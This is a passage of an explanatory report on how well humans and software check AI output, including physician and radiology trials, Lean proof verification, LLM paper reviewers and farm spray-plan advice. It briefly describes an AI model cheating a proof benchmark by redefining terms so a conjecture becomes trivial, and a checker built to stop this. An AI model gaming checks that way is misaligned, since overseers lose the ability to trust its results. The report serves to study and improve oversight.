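Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. This is a reason not to give an extension officer the final say on cassava diseases if the officer is less accurate than the app.

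Physicians have shown the same pattern with language models. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Nobody measured why the physicians didn't benefit. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, in which case the problem would be rejecting correct advice as much as accepting wrong advice.

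The 2024 analysis mostly covers older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found similar results. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons because most experiments never measured the AI alone.

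The newer figures call for some caution because AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The team checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages. Even if they found no errors in a sample of that size, the true error rate could be nearly 10 percent. A large mistake is less likely because the figures agree with the 2024 result, which came from almost entirely different studies.

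Neither analysis shows that review is a bad idea. "The better of the two" is a demanding comparison, because a service often doesn't know in advance which one is better. Choosing the better one after seeing the results also favours whichever got lucky. The averages measure performance rather than losses, so a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they stop the plans that would kill crops. Results vary so much between experiments that a service would have to measure its own reviewers anyway.

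### How a check turns into a formality

Critics of human oversight argue that even a good reviewer will eventually approve almost anything. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and a reviewer who has approved 200 sound plans in a row expects the next one to be sound. Managers also respond to the better record by giving each reviewer more plans. The reviewer gets tired and checks less, and nobody notices because most plans are fine.

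Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, points out in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Breast cancer is present in only about 0.4 percent of North American screening examinations. Sánchez cites research showing that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Reading times fell during the mammogram-category experiment, according to RSNA, although the readers may just have become used to the software.

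Experts' ability to check may also fade. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths called adenomas in the bowel. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4 percent. Differences in the patients or the season may explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, an agronomist who spends years approving drafts may also become worse at spotting a bad one.

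If this argument is right, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than in the experiments above. Between 30 and 50 percent of the advice in the mammogram-category and physician experiments was wrong, while Digital Green's general models contradicted experts on about 3 percent of pesticide questions. But mistakes in the experiments could not harm patients, so the participants may have been less careful than they are at work.

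A large Swedish trial suggests that decline isn't inevitable. MASAI, as reported by Sánchez, assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening supported by AI. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and reduced reading work by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings, a sign of what the readers had missed, were no more common with AI support. The trial involved professional readers looking for rare cancers in real patients, the conditions in which the argument predicts decline.

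Sánchez attributes the mixed results to checking taking much more effort in some tasks than in others. A radiologist can look at a spot the AI has flagged, but checking a written diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. This is still a hypothesis. If it is right, review of farm advice is more likely to stay useful when the officer has a specific question to answer, such as whether a product is registered for the crop, than when the officer has to judge whether a whole plan seems sensible.

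### Getting reviewers to catch more

Experts could counter anchoring by writing down their own answer before seeing the AI's. Sánchez recommends this as part of a conceptual framework but does not measure its benefit. In the missed-cancer experiment, readers could have caught up to 71 percent of the cancers the AI missed, compared with 39 percent, if they had judged first and kept to their judgement. The real gain could be smaller, because readers might have changed their answers to match the AI's once they saw it.

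Judging each case before seeing the AI's advice requires a full assessment every time, which removes most of the time saved by using AI. For a spray plan, it might be enough for the agronomist to read the farmer's question and note which products would be acceptable before opening the AI's draft. That would take a minute or two, and the list for sesame would not include fomesafen.

Explanations have a more mixed record. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared ways of presenting a model's diagnosis to physicians reading scans. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points over no AI, while a plain answer raised it by only 5. That gain is worth some extra reading, but overall accuracy could have risen because physicians accepted right answers more often,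 even if they caught no more wrong ones.

Explanations can also mislead reviewers, because a model can give a persuasive reason for a wrong answer. Sánchez warns that explanations may raise trust without helping doctors tell right answers from wrong ones. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, but the 2026 update found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. A link to the pesticide label is probably more useful than an explanation, because the AI didn't write the label and the reviewer can check the plan against it. The experiment on explanation formats didn't test such links.

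Warnings aimed at particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

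This takes almost no expert time and only three more model queries per case. Unlike the small print above Wu's conversation, the light changes from one answer to the next, so it gives the reader some reason to check particular cases more closely. But the trial can't separate the effect of the light from the effect of the accuracy figure. And when all four models get an answer wrong, a green light could make a reviewer less careful than no light would.

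A service could also keep planting errors indefinitely, as airport security does when software adds images of weapons to scans of real luggage. Reviewers who regularly encounter errors may keep looking for them. It is uncertain how much this would help people who check AI advice, but the service could at least measure what share of the planted errors they catch.

Suppose an officer reviews 15 chemical plans a day, of which 1 percent are wrong, and the service plants one faulty plan for every 20 real ones. The officer reads 5 percent more plans, and the share of faulty ones rises to nearly 6 percent. After 80 working days, the officer has seen 60 planted errors. If the officer caught 42 of them, the catch rate is 70 percent, with a plausible range of 58 to 80 percent. The service would have to keep every planted plan from reaching farmers. It would also need to track how often officers rejected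 sound plans, because expecting planted errors may make them too suspicious.

Sending reviewers fewer, more doubtful cases should also help keep them alert. In the earlier invented example with informative confidence scores, 30 percent of the answers sent for review were wrong, which gives a reviewer good reason to keep reading carefully. However, reviewers would still not see wrong answers that had high confidence scores.

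Adding reviewers offers a more predictable gain, but each extra reviewer would spend about two hours on the paper. If each BMJ reviewer caught 29 percent of the major errors and missed errors independently of the others, two would catch about 49 percent and three about 64 percent. In practice they would catch fewer, because reviewers tend to overlook the same things. Even two experts missed many cancers in the MASAI trial, where standard double reading detected 73.8 percent. That figure counts cancers that appeared before the next screening as missed, although some of these may not have been visible at the time.

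AI-supported reading detected 80.5 percent in the same trial, with much less work. Where good software exists, it may therefore be possible to replace some second readings without losing accuracy. But the trial tested only one AI system in one screening programme, so a farm service would have to test its own combination of readers and software before cutting the number of people who read its herbicide plans.

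Another option is to divide the work so that the expert, not the software, answers the riskiest question. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although the comparison can't show that the division caused the improvement. An advisory service could have software draft the timing, safety instructions and non-chemical measures, and leave the choice of product to an agronomist. The agronomist would spend as long choosing a product as without the software, but wouldn't risk approving a wrong suggestion from it.

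## Whether software can do the checking

Software can take over some checks completely. A database lookup can confirm that a pesticide is registered for a crop, and a proof assistant can confirm that a mathematical proof is valid, both more reliably than a tired expert. Language models can review almost anything, but the best one in a 2026 test found only 71 of 100 planted errors. A person still has to judge whatever these checks don't cover.

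### Rules and registers

A register check shows only whether a product is approved for a crop, but that would have been enough to rule out the fomesafen in Wu's plan. The lookup takes a fraction of a second and works as well on the 200th plan as on the first, so software does this one task better than a technician.

The check depends on current data. If the regulator withdrew a product last week and the service's copy of the register is a month old, the software will approve the product. The software also checks only what someone has written down as a rule. A registered herbicide can still be the wrong choice because the weeds have become resistant to it or the farmer has misidentified them. The software will pass such a plan, since a pass means only that the plan breaks none of the listed rules. Wu also could not have learned from a register check how to control his weeds.

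An exact check can also miss an error it is able to detect, because it is never run on the statement containing the error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skepthical, a program that reviews scientific papers. Language models pick out claims, then one part of the program recalculates the numbers, another checks equations with algebra software, and a third compares citations with the cited papers. In a test on astrophysics papers with planted errors, the program found 36 numerical errors, but the part that recalculates numbers found only 27 of them. It missed the other nine because the program never selected those statements for it to check. The same problem was the main reason for missed citation errors.

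Something similar could happen with a spray plan that gives a product's local nickname. If the software doesn't recognise the name, it may pass the plan without checking that product. It would be safer to hold any plan that lists a product the software can't match.

The lookup should also be compulsory. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, the ability to fetch cited papers, but it never fetched any. Skepthical has to fetch them, and it found 47 percent of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 27 percent for Claude Code. Skepthical had no such advantage on machine-learning papers, probably because the models' training already covered that literature well. Training is less likely to cover the current registrations for a minor crop, so a farm service should require the model to look them up.

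### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician first needs a definition of an even number, such as twice a whole number. The mathematician then writes the two numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, adds them to get 2*m* + 2*n*, and rewrites this as 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number. Each step has to follow from a definition, an earlier step or a result already proved in Lean.

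Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Other parts of Lean help find the steps, but their mistakes do no harm as long as the kernel checks the result. In the First Proof project, several of the AI proofs had gaps hidden behind appeals to "standard arguments", which the kernel doesn't accept in place of a missing step.

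*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the index of Erdős problems, chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

A model might cheat, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used a separate checker called Comparator. It requires the submission to prove exactly the statement given, allows no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the entire proof through the kernel again. Anyone who accepts the result still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment they run in, but doesn't have to trust the model.

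Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved five in total. These results soon became outdated. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs solved many of the 68 problems at once.

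One of the five was among Erdős's oldest problems, from 1931. It concerns sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two selections of numbers have the same sum. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

The kernel's check is enough to accept the result, but it doesn't show why Erdős was wrong. Bloom reworked the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, because he found that easier to understand. Adamczewski and Bloom write that mathematicians haven't yet properly understood any of the five proofs. It also takes experts to judge how new the ideas are. The model disproved another conjecture six times, and at first glance the disproofs seem to contain three different arguments.

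### What the formal statement means

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent resolved nine formal statements covering seven Erdős problems, but unambiguously solved only four of the problems.

In one of the others, the word "density" was ambiguous. The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of the numbers up to *N* that belong to it, as *N* grows. For some sets this share never settles, so mathematicians also use an upper density, based on the highest level it keeps returning to, and a lower density, based on the lowest. The agent disproved the conjecture for ordinary density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. All three versions are legitimate, and checking a proof cannot show which one Erdős had in mind.

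For *FrontierMath Erdős*, volunteers had already written 50 of the 68 formal statements, and software wrote the other 18. Bloom read each of those 18 to confirm that it matched the original problem. This expert check covered a small but critical part of the work, since a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Adamczewski and Bloom don't mention a second reader, so the results depend partly on one person having read the definitions correctly.

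Lean also can't yet handle every question. Some statements need definitions that its mathematical library lacks, and a correct argument may rely on standard results that nobody has put into Lean. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives this as one reason another of its problem sets doesn't use Lean. Each problem in that set has its own program to check the answer, but Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

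Formal proof is even less help with farm advice. Lean could confirm that a dose calculation follows from a label rate and a field's area, but it couldn't prove that sesame survives the herbicide fomesafen, because that depends on how the plant responds.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models don't need a written rule or a formal statement, so they could in principle check anything an expert can. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Paul Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. GPT-5.5 caught the most, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. All the systems together caught 93.

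The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about this.

Litvak didn't count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many were right. Some may have identified real flaws in the original papers. An expert who wanted the benefit of all the systems would have to sort through about 3,600 comments, many of them presumably duplicates, and that might well take longer than reading the papers.

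Zubeldia and colleagues did count false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, with at most four in each copy. Skepthical and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had the highest totals, and the table shows the share of errors each found.

| Type of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
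|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47% | 18% | 53% | 58% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 74% | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| General | 82% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| All errors | 71% | 61% | 77% | 81% |

Citation errors were the hardest to find, because a reviewer often has to know or read the cited paper. The planted errors ranged from subtle to blatant, and the strongest systems found more than half of even the subtle ones.

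On unaltered copies of the papers, only 3 to 4 percent of Skepthical's comments were clearly false. For GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, the figure was 3 percent in astrophysics and 13 percent in machine learning. Comments about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30 percent of them were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. These are percentages of the comments made, not overcorrection rates, which would be percentages of the correct statements in a paper.

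The team that ran this test also built Skepthical, and Skepthical's advantage depends on what it is compared with. With shorter instructions, GPT-5.5 found 69 percent of the errors in astrophysics and 76 percent in machine learning, almost the same as Skepthical, but it raised many more false alarms. Language models decided which errors each review had found, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper.

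### Why the percentages don't compare

Other tests have produced much lower figures. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, used 115 papers with one logical error planted in each. Their own reviewer found 27 percent of the errors, and the next best found 21 percent. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers, and two models found 12 percent of them.

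These tests measured different things, so their results, which run from 12 to 81 percent of errors caught, are not a range for AI reviewers in general. The models also differed. ProReviewer runs on a small model with 8 billion parameters, and Alharbi's two models were older ones that anyone can download. Instructions matter as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers when Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report, and 37 percent when they gave it detailed instructions. A single sentence telling Alharbi's models to verify claims raised their rate from 12 to 22 percent.

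Experimenters partly choose how hard the planted errors are. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models quickly found them, so he made the next ones harder. The best score could have been 95 if he had stopped earlier, or 40 if he had gone further. The scoring rules also differ. Fang and colleagues counted an error only if the final review listed it as a weakness, so some of the failures were errors that the program had noted while reading but left out.

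Comparing these figures with human catch rates is even riskier. The BMJ's reviewers found 29 percent of the major errors, but they may have stopped once they had enough reasons to reject the paper, which would not apply to GPT-5.5. None of these four studies asked people to find the errors in the same altered papers that the models checked. The best models may well be better than people at this narrow task, but the gap between 71 and 29 percent is poor evidence for it.

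Planted errors may also be easier for software to find than a model's own mistakes. Many of them contradict something else in the same paper, such as a number in the abstract that doesn't match the table. Wu's plan was consistent throughout, and finding its mistake required knowing that fomesafen kills sesame.

### Scoring advice to rice growers

In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models judge farm advice as crop scientists do. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for a rice farm in Fukushima, Japan, from three years of data on its yields, soil and weather, then revise it ten times, running new analyses each time. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on criteria such as practicality and scientific credibility, without knowing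 which version was which.

The models gave much higher scores than the scientists did, by an average of 1.4 to 2.3 points depending on the criterion, but they ranked the versions in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.58 for clarity to 0.90 for scientific credibility. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 11 versions to rank.

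| Version | Crop scientists' average score | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Scientists' favourite (third revision) | 4.9 | not given |
| Models' favourite (fourth revision) | not given | 6.2 |
| Last revision | 2.6 | 5.2 |

The scientists rated the last revision much lower than the first draft, while the models rated it slightly higher. A service that released any advice with a model score of 5 or more would have sent farmers the version that the scientists scored 2.6. Model scores could help a service choose among drafts, but they aren't a safe way to decide whether a draft is good enough.

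Individual models also varied widely in how closely they agreed with the scientists. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the version each model rated highest with the version the scientists rated highest, on each of the seven criteria and on the overall score. Gemini 3.0 Pro came within one revision of the scientists' choice on seven of the eight comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one. This is a good reason not to let a model approve its own work, although it is a single case.

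Both groups gave the later versions higher marks for considering costs, even though the farm's data contained no prices or costs to support the model's economic reasoning. The scientists weren't necessarily fooled, because the criterion covered only whether the advice addressed costs, not whether the figures were sound. But a service that used such scores as a check would reward invented economic reasoning, whether a person or a model did the scoring.

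### When two checkers miss the same errors

Adding a second checker to make up for a weak one helps only if the second catches errors that the first misses. Suppose two checkers each catch 70 percent of errors. If they miss errors independently, the second catches 70 percent of what the first missed, and 9 percent of all errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and 30 percent get through.

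Most pairs fall in between. If *c* is the catch rate of both checkers and *r* is the correlation between the errors they catch, the share that both miss is:

(1 − *c*)² + *r* · *c*(1 − *c*)

The value of *r* ranged from 0.2 to 0.54 among the reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues compared on astrophysics papers. At those values, two checkers that each catch 70 percent of errors would both miss between 13 and 20 percent of them, compared with 9 percent if the checkers were independent. A second checker is still worth having, particularly if it costs a few cents per paper.

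In Litvak's test, 7 of the 100 errors got past all 11 systems and settings. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of any one error getting past all of them would have been about 1 in 6,500. The systems were all bad at noticing that information was missing, so adding more of them would probably not have helped much.

Running the same model again is the least useful second check. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three more times and found no additional errors. Models from different companies should differ more in the errors they catch, and so should checks that work in different ways. Skepthical and Claude Code, for example, caught almost unrelated sets of numerical and citation errors. For spray plans, a register check and an agronomist are therefore likely to work better together than two chatbots, which may have learned from the same web pages.

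An expert can also become more likely to make the same errors as the software, as in the missed-cancer experiment. This is another reason for the expert to decide before seeing what the software found.

### Software that screens for experts

The most common proposal is to have software read everything and pass suspicious cases to an expert. As with escalation by confidence score, the expert never sees the errors that the software misses. If the software flags 70 percent of the bad plans and the expert confirms 90 percent of those, the service catches 63 percent of the bad plans.

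If the expert instead reads every plan and the software then checks each one independently, together they could catch as many as 91 percent of errors, assuming each catches 70 percent alone and the expert acts on every correct flag. This saves no expert time. It makes sense for herbicide plans, where a missed error can destroy a crop, while screening by software makes more sense for advice where a mistake does little harm.

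Yamaguchi and colleagues propose a version of screening for services that produce several drafts. Experts first score a small set of drafts, and the service keeps only the models that agree with the experts about which draft is best. It excludes any model related to the one that wrote the advice. The remaining models then choose the best draft of each new piece of advice, and an expert reads only that one. The models are used only for ranking, which they did fairly well, and a person judges quality. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe this as guidance from a single case study and haven't tested whether it works.

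Screening is more useful when the expert can quickly see why the software flagged something. ProReviewer keeps a log of what it found in each section of a paper, and every criticism has to cite an entry. Two people checked 120 of its comments on strengths and weaknesses against the logs and the papers, and judged 84 percent correct. Many of the mistakes came from reading the wrong row or column of a table, which a person can confirm in seconds if the log shows where to look. Fang and colleagues didn't measure how much time the log saved, or whether it led reviewers to catch more errors.

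Few studies have directly tested software and experts working in this order. In the Gemini test on Erdős problems, most of the answers that passed the software's screening still had flawed proofs. The Swedish breast-screening trial is much more encouraging, but its software had a single, well-defined task.

The automated judge in Ghana is the closest thing to a test of this for farm advice. If the officers had read only the 18 drafts it flagged, they would have saved most of their reading time but missed three drafts they would otherwise have changed. The result is promising, but the judge's verdicts were never used to decide which drafts the officers read.
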